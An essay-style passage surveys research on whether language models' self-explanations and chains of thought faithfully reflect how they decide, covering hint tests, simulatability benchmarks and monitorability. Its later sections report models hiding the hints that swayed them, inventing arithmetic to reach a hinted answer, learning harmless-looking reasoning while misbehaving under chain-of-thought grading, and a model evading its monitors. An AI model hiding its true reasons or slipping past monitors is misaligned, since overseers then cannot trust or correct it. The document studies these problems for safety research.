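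In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) asked 60 people to explain their moves aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds and switched on the microphone. Software turned the speech into text, which players could correct immediately or when they reviewed the whole game at the end. This produced more than 2,000 moves, each paired with the player's reason for it.

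The researchers then treated explanation as a translation problem. They turned each position into a sequence of symbols and added the frog's location, its latest move and the number of lives left. A neural network of a kind used for translation learned to turn this sequence into an English sentence. The researchers trained two versions of the network. The focused-view version received only the seven-by-seven block of squares around the frog, and tended to produce short sentences about immediate dangers. For a move to the right, its explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front. The complete-view version received the whole board, with a random fifth of the squares blanked out during training to keep it from relying on accidental patterns. For the same move, its explanation was that being nearer the centre would leave more time to react to a car from either side.

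In the first of two studies, 128 people watched five short videos, each showing a move, and rated three explanations of each move. One came from the network, one was a player's explanation that three researchers had agreed was the best, and one was a player's explanation picked at random from the whole collection. Half the participants saw the network's focused-view explanations and half saw its complete-view ones. They rated how far each explanation gave them confidence in the frog, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The network's explanations scored higher than the random ones on all four measures, but lower than the best human ones. Outscoring the random explanations was easy, as Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge, because a random explanation usually describes a different situation.

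In the second study, 65 other people compared the two versions directly. They preferred the complete-view sentences by 48 to 15 for confidence in the frog, by 46 to 17 for a robot that had made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for one that had done something unexpected. They liked the detail and the signs of planning ahead. One participant wanted to know the steps that had led to a mistake so they could correct the reasoning.

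The sentences could not have provided that, because they imitate the reasons that human players gave and need not reflect the agent's own. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge this. The network received the position and the move, but nothing about how the player had chosen it, so two players who made the same move in the same position for different reasons would get the same explanation. The moves in the videos came from human players, so the studies couldn't have tested whether the sentences matched an agent's reasons. Some participants judged a sentence by asking whether they would have given the same reason themselves, which tests plausibility.

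People's preference for complete-view explanations makes the problem worse. The researchers found that a program could learn to play Frogger well when it saw only a small area around the frog. An explanation of its move based on the complete view could mention a log the program had never seen, and people would probably prefer that explanation to one limited to what the program saw.

Joyce Chai, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, told Communications of the ACM that the sentences justify the moves without trying to explain the agent's decision process. Ehsan and colleagues reply that people also communicate well by giving plausible motives, whether or not those motives match what happened in their brains, and that more technical explanations can be added where they are needed. Ehsan's colleague Mark Riedl gave MIT Technology Review the example of the commentators on a match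 between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Their talk of what AlphaGo was thinking didn't describe how it worked, but he felt he needed it to follow the game. This is a good defence of commentary for spectators, but such commentary doesn't help someone who has to find out why a system went wrong.

SHRDLU and MYCIN gave true reasons because their developers had built them out of steps that people could read. This limited them to subjects that somebody could write down in advance. Rationale generation ignored how a player made decisions, so it could work for any player, including a human one, but its explanations lacked the link to the decision process that had made the older ones faithful. It also still needed new recordings for each new game. Language models can explain almost any request without such recordings, but their explanations do not come from a tree of goals, as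 those of SHRDLU and MYCIN did.

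## When asked why, does a language model say what happened?

SHRDLU answered "why?" by looking up the goal that had led it to act. A language model that has just chosen Mill Lane keeps no list of goals, but it can draw on the text of the conversation, the activations it computed from that text, and what it learned in training about how people explain things.

### What the model has to go on

The text contains the client's request, both listings and the model's reply, which is enough for a sensible guess. Anyone who read it could point out that the client works from home and that Station Road backs on to a railway. A different language model, given the same text and asked to explain "its" choice, could probably do so just as fluently.

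The activations contain more information than the text. The model computes a new set for every token, and its attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. During the conversation, the software usually stores the numbers that attention needs. If it has deleted them, it can recompute practically the same numbers by running the same model over the same text. So when the model starts its explanation, it can in principle use what it computed about the railway when it wrote "Mill Lane", even if it never mentioned the railway.

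This access is limited because each layer can read only what had reached that same layer at earlier tokens. If the model chose Mill Lane in its last few layers, only those layers can read that choice at later tokens, and by then little computation is left to put it into words.

The model also learned from many human explanations of why someone rented one flat and not another. It can match these explanations to the listings without using any information about how it made the choice, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do.

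"I chose Mill Lane because it's quieter" could come from any of these sources or a mixture of them, and the client couldn't tell which from the sentence alone.

### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the client's question can't get a real explanation. He uses the word as explainable AI researchers usually do, to mean a description of some part of the mechanism behind an output, such as the training data, the activations or the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). He points out that when a model is asked for an explanation, it predicts one token after another, as it did for the answer, and nothing in this procedure makes it examine how it produced that answer. If it has no access to that information, the explanation can't reflect it, "accurately or otherwise". Sarkar concludes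 that the model is producing text that resembles an explanation, which he calls an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe.

Sarkar thinks the explanation has no connection to the mechanism, even when the model gives its answer and explanation in reply to a single prompt, such as "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer." He accepts that each part can then influence the other, and that the answer may improve.

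The argument depends on the claim that the model lacks access to information about how it produced the answer. Sarkar states this as a condition and then treats it as met, but attention layers can reach earlier activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of a model using something it had computed earlier but not written down. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations at the line break included patterns for "rabbit" and "habit", and it went on to end the line with "rabbit". Weakening those patterns at the line break and strengthening one for "green" changed the probability of the last word. Doing the same at other tokens had no effect. The researchers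 found planning of this kind in about half of the poems they examined.

The couplet shows that a model can use earlier activations for something, though not that it uses them when it explains itself. That is enough to undermine the claim that an accurate report is impossible in theory.

Sarkar's definition is also too demanding for the client's purposes. He acknowledges that people rarely mention neurons when they explain what they did, and that their explanations still work well enough in everyday life. If deleting the railway from the listing would reverse the choice, then "because it's quieter" gets something right about how the model chose, even though it doesn't mention activations. A model without access to its real process can also explain it correctly by guessing well.

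Sarkar is right, though, that users may take a fluent explanation as evidence that the model has looked into its own workings. He gives the example of New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were and could be found in legal databases. That wasn't a question about why ChatGPT had cited the cases, but the same misplaced trust would affect an answer to "why?". Sarkar suggests that chatbots should respond to such questions with a disclaimer that they are "incapable of explaining [their] own behaviour". Researchers can only find out whether that disclaimer would be true by testing how often the explanations match what happened.

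### How Claude said it added 36 and 59

In one simple case, Lindsey and colleagues could compare a model's explanation directly with its workings. They had built a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing many of the model's activations with 30 million "features". Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the state of Texas or a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers could trace which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested these hypotheses by strengthening or weakening features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

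Researchers traced how the model completed "36+59=" and found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other worked out only the last digit. Because 36 ends in 6 and 59 ends in 9, a feature that acted like an entry in an addition table indicated that the sum must end in 5. The model then combined the two results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

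The researchers also asked the model for the sum in conversation, requesting a one-word answer, and it gave 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when the researchers traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

The model's explanation was partly right. The model had combined the 6 with the 9, and it had memorised the result much as people do. But the explanation also described carrying a 1 and adding the tens, while the trace shows a rough estimate of the whole sum.

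Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. In training, it developed whatever arithmetic helped it predict the right answer. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe the schoolbook method. This account is convincing, but the researchers traced only how the model produced 95, so they didn't observe the imitation directly.

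Attention might have reached the activations containing the estimate near 92 when the model wrote its explanation, but the explanation was still inaccurate. However, this is a single sum, given to a small model released in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they published cases where it worked. Nobody could use it to check every explanation a model gives. Choosing between two flats is also a much messier computation than adding two numbers.

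### Planted hints

Researchers can test explanations without looking inside the model by introducing a cause themselves, as the experimenter Maier did when he set the cord swinging. Suppose someone sends the flats request twice, and the second time adds the sentence "A property expert I know thinks the answer is Station Road." If the model switches to Station Road and gives the lower rent as its reason, the explanation omits something that affected the answer. The rent may also have mattered, but the client would not learn of the expert's influence from the explanation.

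A counterfactual test changes one part of the input to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Turpin, Michael and colleagues developed the best-known version for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a cue that pointed towards a particular answer, and counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model changed its answer but the explanation did not mention the cue. They and later researchers found many such cases, often in chains of thought.

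The test works only on models that take the hint. If a model ignores the property expert and sticks to Mill Lane, its explanation is right not to mention the expert, and the researcher learns nothing about whether the rest of it is true. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) say in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that leading models now ignore the hint so often that the test has become unsuitable for them. In a summary of the same work, they say that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such cues reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the test for its later model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its report on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

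Newer models have become harder to mislead with an obvious hint. This improves how they answer, but it doesn't show that they explain themselves better. An influence that the researchers didn't think to plant could still affect the answer without appearing in the explanation.

Another approach is to ask for an explanation that researchers can check by running the model again. If the explanation is that the model would have chosen Station Road without the railway, a researcher can delete the railway from the request, start a new conversation and see what the model chooses. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) used checks like this on three kinds of self-explanation, including explanations that name the important words in the input. Faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task, so the paper concluded that people can't generally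 trust self-explanations. It also found no reason to put more trust in free-form explanations, such as "because it's quieter", which this kind of check can't test.

### Guessing the answer to the next question

Researchers can still test a free-form explanation by checking whether the model behaves as the explanation leads people to expect. A client who hears that the model chose Mill Lane because it is quiet will expect the model to reject a flat above a nightclub. Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

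In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a mainly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. Anyone who read this would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca too, but when the researchers asked, it answered that it isn't. The explanation was coherent and its facts were correct, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer the related question.

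To find out how common this is, Chen and colleagues used language models to write several related questions for each explanation. People then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. They had to follow the explanation where it was relevant, but could fill gaps with common sense. For instance, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. The researchers set aside questions for which the explanation implied no answer and put the rest to the model. They defined the explanation's precision as the share of these questions that the model answered as people expected.

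When the models explained their answers afterwards, precision on yes/no questions that required several facts was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, precision was 85% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4, although GPT-4 replaced the human judges for this task. Asking the models to reason before answering made no clear difference.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Random guessing would get about half of the yes/no questions right, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation. Someone who knows a lot about Morocco, and knows that GPT-4 is usually correct, could do well by answering the questions themselves.

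Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and logical. These ratings had almost no correlation (about 0.01 or 0.02) with precision, which measures how well explanations help people predict the model. Inconsistent rating can't account for this, because the raters agreed with one another much more, at about 0.38. Training a model to give explanations that people approve of may therefore not produce explanations that help anyone predict it. This fits the hypothesis of Agarwal and colleagues that training rewards plausibility, though Chen and colleagues didn't train any models to test it.

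### A benchmark on which no explanation helped

Later in 2023, Mills, Su and colleagues added the comparison that Chen and colleagues had left out. In *ALMANACS*, they tested whether an observer who saw explanations would predict a model better than one who saw only its answers. Their benchmark, a standard set of test questions, avoided questions with a correct answer. Otherwise, they point out, an "explanation" that merely taught the observer calculus would help predict any model that was good at calculus.

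The test used yes/no questions about subjects such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and harmful requests. Each question came from a template with five gaps, and each gap had 15 possible fillings, so a small change in wording could alter the whole situation. The observer, GPT-4, saw ten similar questions with the model's answers and, in some conditions, explanations. It then estimated how likely the model was to answer yes to a new question, which came without an explanation. The explanations could therefore help only if they revealed something general about how the model decides.

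The researchers tested four kinds of explanation. One was the model's own account of its reasoning. Another showed a similar question to which the model had given a noticeably different answer, and the remaining two listed the words that had mattered most according to different calculations. They scored the observer by the distance between its estimates and the model's real probabilities, so lower was better:

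| What GPT-4 saw, besides the ten questions and answers | Distance for the first model | Distance for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The model's own reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Words that mattered, by attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Words that mattered, by a second calculation | 0.10 | 0.09 |

None of the explanations reliably helped, and for the second model its own reasons made the predictions slightly worse.

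This might have happened because GPT-4 was bad at using explanations. To rule that out, Mills and colleagues built an artificial "model" that followed a simple formula, and wrote explanations that they knew to be true. A vague explanation cut the distance from 0.54 to 0.30, and one that gave the formula's weights cut it to 0.16. They also had ten people make predictions for 40 hours each. The people did worse than GPT-4 on most of the material. Overall, the explanations made no clear difference to their predictions either, although the models' own reasons did help with hiring decisions.

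The result is solid for the models Mills and colleagues tested, but those had only three billion and seven billion parameters and were much weaker than GPT-4. Chen and colleagues had already found GPT-4's explanations more precise than GPT-3.5's, so there was some reason to expect better results from stronger models.

### A more favourable result in 2026

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available at the end of 2025. They took questions from seven existing datasets. In one, a model reads a short description of a patient and predicts whether the patient has heart disease. In others, it predicts whether an employee will leave a company, or decides whom a driverless car should save.

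For each case, the researchers found another from the same collection that differed in at most about two details, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. Because these cases came from real records, they didn't contain combinations that make no medical sense, which earlier methods had sometimes produced. The driverless-car dilemmas needed a different procedure. This gave the researchers 7,000 pairs. Five language models, four of which were also among the 18, acted as observers. For each pair, they were given the first case and the tested model's answer to it, and predicted its answer to the second, once without its explanation and once with it.

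The researchers called their measure normalised simulatability gain, or NSG. It compares the observers' accuracy in the two conditions:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with exp}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without exp}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without exp}}}$$

The fraction is the improvement that the explanations bring, divided by the largest improvement possible. An observer who is already right 90% of the time, for example, can gain at most 10 percentage points.

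The flats show how it works. The numbers here are invented. Suppose researchers write 100 variations on the request, each changing one or two details of the listings, such as the rent or the railway. An observer who knows only that the system originally chose Mill Lane predicts its choice correctly in 70 of them. After reading "because it's quieter, and you work from home", the observer gets 79 right:

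$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.79 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = \frac{0.09}{0.30} = 0.30$$

The explanation removed 30% of the observer's mistakes. If the observer had instead read the false explanation about the shops and dropped to 64 correct predictions, the NSG would be −0.20. A score of 1 would mean the explanation made every prediction correct, and a score of 0 would mean it didn't help.

All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11% for the smallest to 37% for the best. With Claude Opus 4.5, the observers' accuracy rose from 74% to 81%, which is an NSG of 28%. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, bigger models weren't consistently better. The NSG also varied by subject, averaging 43% for predicting diabetes and only 6% for the driverless-car dilemmas, where the explanations of several smaller models made the observers' predictions worse.

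Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using both people and language models as observers. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

The study is much better evidence about current models than the ALMANACS result, but the two don't contradict each other. The observers in 2026 read an explanation of a nearly identical case, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 had to work out a general lesson from explanations of other cases. When Mayne and colleagues let the second case differ from the first in more details, the score fell. A client could probably use an explanation to predict how the model would treat the same two flats at a different rent, but it would be less useful for predicting how the model would choose a hotel.

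### Would any good explanation have helped?

An explanation might help observers simply because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues swapped each model's explanation for one by a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3. They did this for the top three models in each family:

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
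|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, observers predicted a model's answers better from its own explanation than from another model's. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the person had joined, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed the person's education and length of service, the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted the model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

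Mayne and colleagues take the gap as evidence of privileged access, which is knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer could not get from its inputs and outputs. The gap is real but small, since an explanation from a model in a different family provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Without an explanation, the observers expected the answer to change far too often. Reading one made them more cautious, which may account for part of the benefit.

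The comparison also favors the model's own explanation, because the other model was explaining its own answer, which happened to be the same, and wasn't trying to describe the model that the observers had to predict. In the rental study by Morris and colleagues, the observers were trying to describe the person whose choices they had seen. A language model that studied a hundred of GPT-5.2's decisions might likewise explain GPT-5.2 as well as GPT-5.2 does. The experiment shows that a model's explanation contains something specific to that model, but not that an outsider couldn't discover it. In their summary, Mayne and colleagues also allow for a simpler possibility than introspection, that a model learns some facts about its own habits during training.

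### Explanations that misled every observer

Mayne and colleagues report figures for ten models. Depending on the model, all five observers made a wrong prediction after 6% to 15% of explanations. They call these explanations "egregious" in their summary and "highly misleading" in the full paper. The smallest models had the highest rates, and the leading models' rates were mostly between 6% and 9%.

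In one of the worst examples, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a driverless car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, that principle still implied carrying straight on, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Its explanation never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

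That example, which looks like a model concealing a bias, wasn't typical. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the researchers had changed education or occupation, but not if they had changed race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant details, and weren't covering up prejudice.

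The label "highly misleading" is a little too strong for some of these cases. It covers every case in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation, including any in which they would have been wrong without it. Still, a client who relies on a model's explanations every day should expect to be misled fairly often, and won't be able to tell when from wording such as "because it's quieter". Mayne and colleagues found in a first experiment that explanations tended to be more helpful when the model's stated confidence was higher, which might give the client a hint, but not a reliable one.

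### What the score misses

A good score shows that an explanation predicts behaviour, but not that it describes the process behind that behaviour. The score also covers only the changes that researchers make. In the invented test of the flats, every variation changed a detail of the listings, such as the rent or the railway. If the system favours whichever flat comes first in the message, and Mill Lane always comes first, "because it's quieter" could still get a respectable score, and the test would miss the effect of the order.

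Randomness is another problem, because a model may answer the same request with Mill Lane on one run and Station Road on the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't treat a single run as proof that an explanation is faithful or unfaithful. It also considers current tests unsuitable for self-explanations and doubts that these explanations come from genuine introspection. To check how much randomness had affected their own results, Mayne and colleagues asked two of the models the same questions many times. They estimated that perfect predictions of each model's usual answer would have scored 78% and 91%, while the models' explanations scored 36% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the failures but not most.

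A completely faithful explanation would mention the role of chance. If the system picks Mill Lane on six runs out of ten, its explanation should include the fact that the choice could easily have gone the other way. Mayne and colleagues never found this in a model's explanation. A human assistant who found the choice difficult would probably say so, and the client would then know that Station Road was also worth looking at.

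The study is also weak evidence about the other parts of the assistant's report. Each question had two possible answers, and the models had no obvious incentive to misrepresent their reasons. The researchers randomized whether the explanation came before or after the answer, with about half in each position, so the scores don't isolate what happens when someone asks "why?" afterwards. Researchers have only begun to apply simulatability to longer pieces of writing, where many different outputs could fit the same explanation. None of these tests has measured how well a system can tell a client what it took "better" to mean or what it left out of its comparison.

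## Can the record a system makes while working serve as its explanation?

When a client asks "Why Mill Lane?" after the booking, the model writes a new answer. But the system may already have left two records of its work. One is the chain of thought, which the model writes itself and which might include "Station Road backs on to the railway, client works from home". The other is the action log, which ordinary software writes automatically. It lists the commands the system sent to other software and the replies it got, such as a booking request to the letting agent at 10:07.

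Ericsson and Simon trusted what people say while thinking aloud more than the answers they give to questions later. A chain of thought has a further advantage over a reason written afterwards, because it comes before the choice and can help cause it. Researchers can test whether it did by editing the text and letting the model continue from the edited version.

### When a model needs to write its steps down

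Whether the chain of thought affects the answer depends largely on how hard the task is. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is true of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. Attention can carry information to later tokens, but never to a lower layer. The model can start a new round of computation from a result in the top layers only by writing it down, because the written token is then processed from the bottom layer up. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, must therefore pass through the text at some point.

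Suppose the client asks which flat would cost less over two years, given a rent rise after the first year, a season ticket from each address and different heating bills. A model would probably have to write down some totals to work this out, and a wrong total would lead to a wrong answer. It could pick the quieter of two flats without writing anything down. Models often write out reasons they don't need, which Korbak and colleagues call a propensity to think out loud, but leaving one out won't make the answer worse.

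Even text that a model needs might not be readable, since a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use words as people do, because they learned from human writing. They warn that heavy training on correct answers alone could weaken this tendency.

A simple way to test whether a written step explains an answer is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model that works out √144 by writing that 144 = 12 × 12. When researchers delete that step, the model still answers 12. It may have memorised the root or have several ways of reaching it. The deleted step was true and relevant, so a reader would have taken it for the reason, but the answer didn't depend on it. The paper also reviews experiments in which models solved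 more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. So a chain of thought can improve an answer just by letting the model do more computation, whatever the words mean.

### Hints that the chain of thought leaves out

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the planted-hint test to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers gave the models hints such as "the answer is C" and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Barez and colleagues report that it did in about 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

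Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps that ended in 4, and made up some of the arithmetic to get there. A reader who didn't know about the hint would have seen what looked like an ordinary mistake in the working.

Later results are higher but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and found that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases in which it had influenced the answer. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's experiment, and Barez and colleagues cite a third experiment in which it scored 59%. These three scores for the same model suggest that the rate depends heavily on which hints researchers plant and how they decide whether the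 text mentions them. None of these figures should be read as the share of a model's explanations that are honest.

Barez and colleagues argue from evidence of this kind that a chain of thought is not an explanation. They say that an explanation's steps must be sound, that the answer must depend on them, and that they must disclose every relevant cause. A chain of thought that leaves out a hint the model used fails the third condition. It fails the first when the model corrects a mistake without mentioning it. For example, a model may calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then add up the perimeter using the correct length, 13. This is more damaging than a missing hint, because anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

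Barez and colleagues suspect that the design of transformers causes the problem. A model can work along several routes at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59, but a text has to present steps one after another. Any readable chain of thought would therefore leave out some of the routes that contributed. They admit that most of the evidence for this comes from small models. They don't want developers to abandon the chain of thought, which still helps experts check an answer, but they object to treating it as a view of the model's workings without further tests. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used the technique treated it this way.

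### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses leaving something out with getting it wrong. They repeated the test on three small models, using hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and counted at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same chains.

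In one of these tests, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on the text. For Llama-3.2-3B, the answer changed for roughly 20% to 40% of the chains that did not mention the professor. For the other two models, the figure was mostly below 20%. In another test, they trained the model to forget the content of a single step and checked whether it then answered differently. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

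Zaman and Srivastava also ran each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would mention the hint. With 16 attempts, the chance of mentioning the professor was almost 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. They take the rise with more attempts as a sign that the earlier explanations were merely incomplete.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If a model mentions the hint with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one mention in $k$ independent attempts is

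$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.13$ and $k = 16$, that comes to 0.89. A model that conceals the professor's influence seven times out of eight would therefore pass about nine times in ten, although the client normally gets only one explanation. More attempts made little difference when the researchers gave the hint through hidden labels or black squares beside the right answer, so the models hardly ever mentioned those influences.

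The tests with dots and forgotten steps are better evidence, but they show that the answer depended on the text, not that the text was accurate. A hint can also act through the chain of thought. If a property expert recommends Station Road, the model may begin with the rents, focus on the £60, and conclude from there that Station Road is best. Every sentence could be true, and the choice could depend on them, but the client would never learn why the model began with the rents. Zaman and Srivastava found that chains of thought that never mentioned the hint still carried part of its influence. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that a reader looking for gaps in the logic will struggle to detect such nudges. This explanation can fairly be called incomplete instead of false, but it still leaves out the recommendation, which matters to a client who would have ignored the expert.

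### Harder clues

A model can understand a clue such as "the answer is C" without needing to write anything. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examines what happens when a model has to work to understand the clue.

METR's researchers chose mathematics questions that the models consistently got wrong, so if a model answered correctly after receiving a clue, it must have used the clue. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, which made lucky guesses unlikely. The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an exchange of emails about a donkey eating a piece of pasta, in which the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser. The researchers also asked each model to solve the clues without a chain of thought. If the model gave the right solution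 a probability of 1% or less, they counted the clue as one that required written reasoning.

METR then collected 21,272 runs with clues of this kind from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. The model plausibly hid both the clue and the reasoning needed to understand it in only three of them. METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the chains of thought, without seeing the clues, and judge whether the model that wrote them had used one. Across easy and hard clues, o3 identified 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

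The result depends on a generous definition. METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. In METR's own example, a model falsely claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then does the rest of the calculation correctly. This counts as faithful because the steps are there. When METR counted a chain of thought as faithful only if it acknowledged the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with hard clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues at all, and it says the prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

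The evidence is strong for METR's purpose, which was to find out whether developers can spot dangerous behaviour that takes several steps of planning. The client's problem is different because a model can choose between two flats without writing anything down, so the deciding factor may never appear in the text. A chain of thought that adds up two years of costs deserves much more trust than one that ends "so the quieter flat is better".

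### Why grading the reasoning can make it less truthful

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader (often another language model) scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Korbak and colleagues point out that if the grader scores only the final answer, training puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought except to help the model get the answer right. The chain of thought may then include things that the model has learned to keep out of its replies.

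Suppose the grader also reads the chain of thought, and marks the model down for writing "Mill Lane is first on the list, that'll do". Training can then raise the score by making the model compare the flats properly, or by making it write a convincing comparison and pick the first flat anyway. The grader can't tell these apart, so it rewards both. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and others in which models trained with this kind of grading learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to behave badly.

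Training can also affect the chain of thought indirectly. The same parameters produce the chain of thought and the final reply, so training the reply to please people may affect the reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues don't say whether developers should show the chain of thought to users. Users could report problems in it, but a company that publishes its model's reasoning has a reason to make it look respectable. The more people treat the chain of thought as an explanation, the more tempted developers will be to train it for appearance. Korbak and colleagues accept that grading the steps might sometimes improve a model's reasoning enough to justify making the chain of thought a less reliable record.

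OpenAI says it avoids penalising bad reasoning during reinforcement learning, so its graders aren't supposed to score the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reports that they sometimes did by mistake, which affected some released models to a limited extent. The company corrected the training and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by a reviewer at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research who had discussed the matter with OpenAI staff, mostly agrees. The finding is reassuring about a small amount of grading, but it doesn't show how much would be safe.

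### How readable is the reasoning of current models?

Because faithfulness is hard to measure, many researchers now measure monitorability instead. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines this as how well a monitor can predict properties of a system's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. A chain of thought can leave out a great deal and still be monitorable if it contains the information the monitor needs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that are easier to apply, both scored by a language model. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer it contains. The scores could still mislead, because the model may not have reached its answer through the reasoning in the text, even if a reader could.

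OpenAI's earlier results were encouraging because models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't seem to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' lack of control as a safeguard. A chain of thought is easier to believe when the model has little control over it, just as a person's muttering is easier to believe when it's involuntary.

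OpenAI's newest model has weakened that case. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. It sometimes escaped its monitors' notice in tests that pushed it to do so. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over “unchecked alien intelligence”* quotes Astra's model card as reporting significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so Astra writing less can't fully explain the decline.

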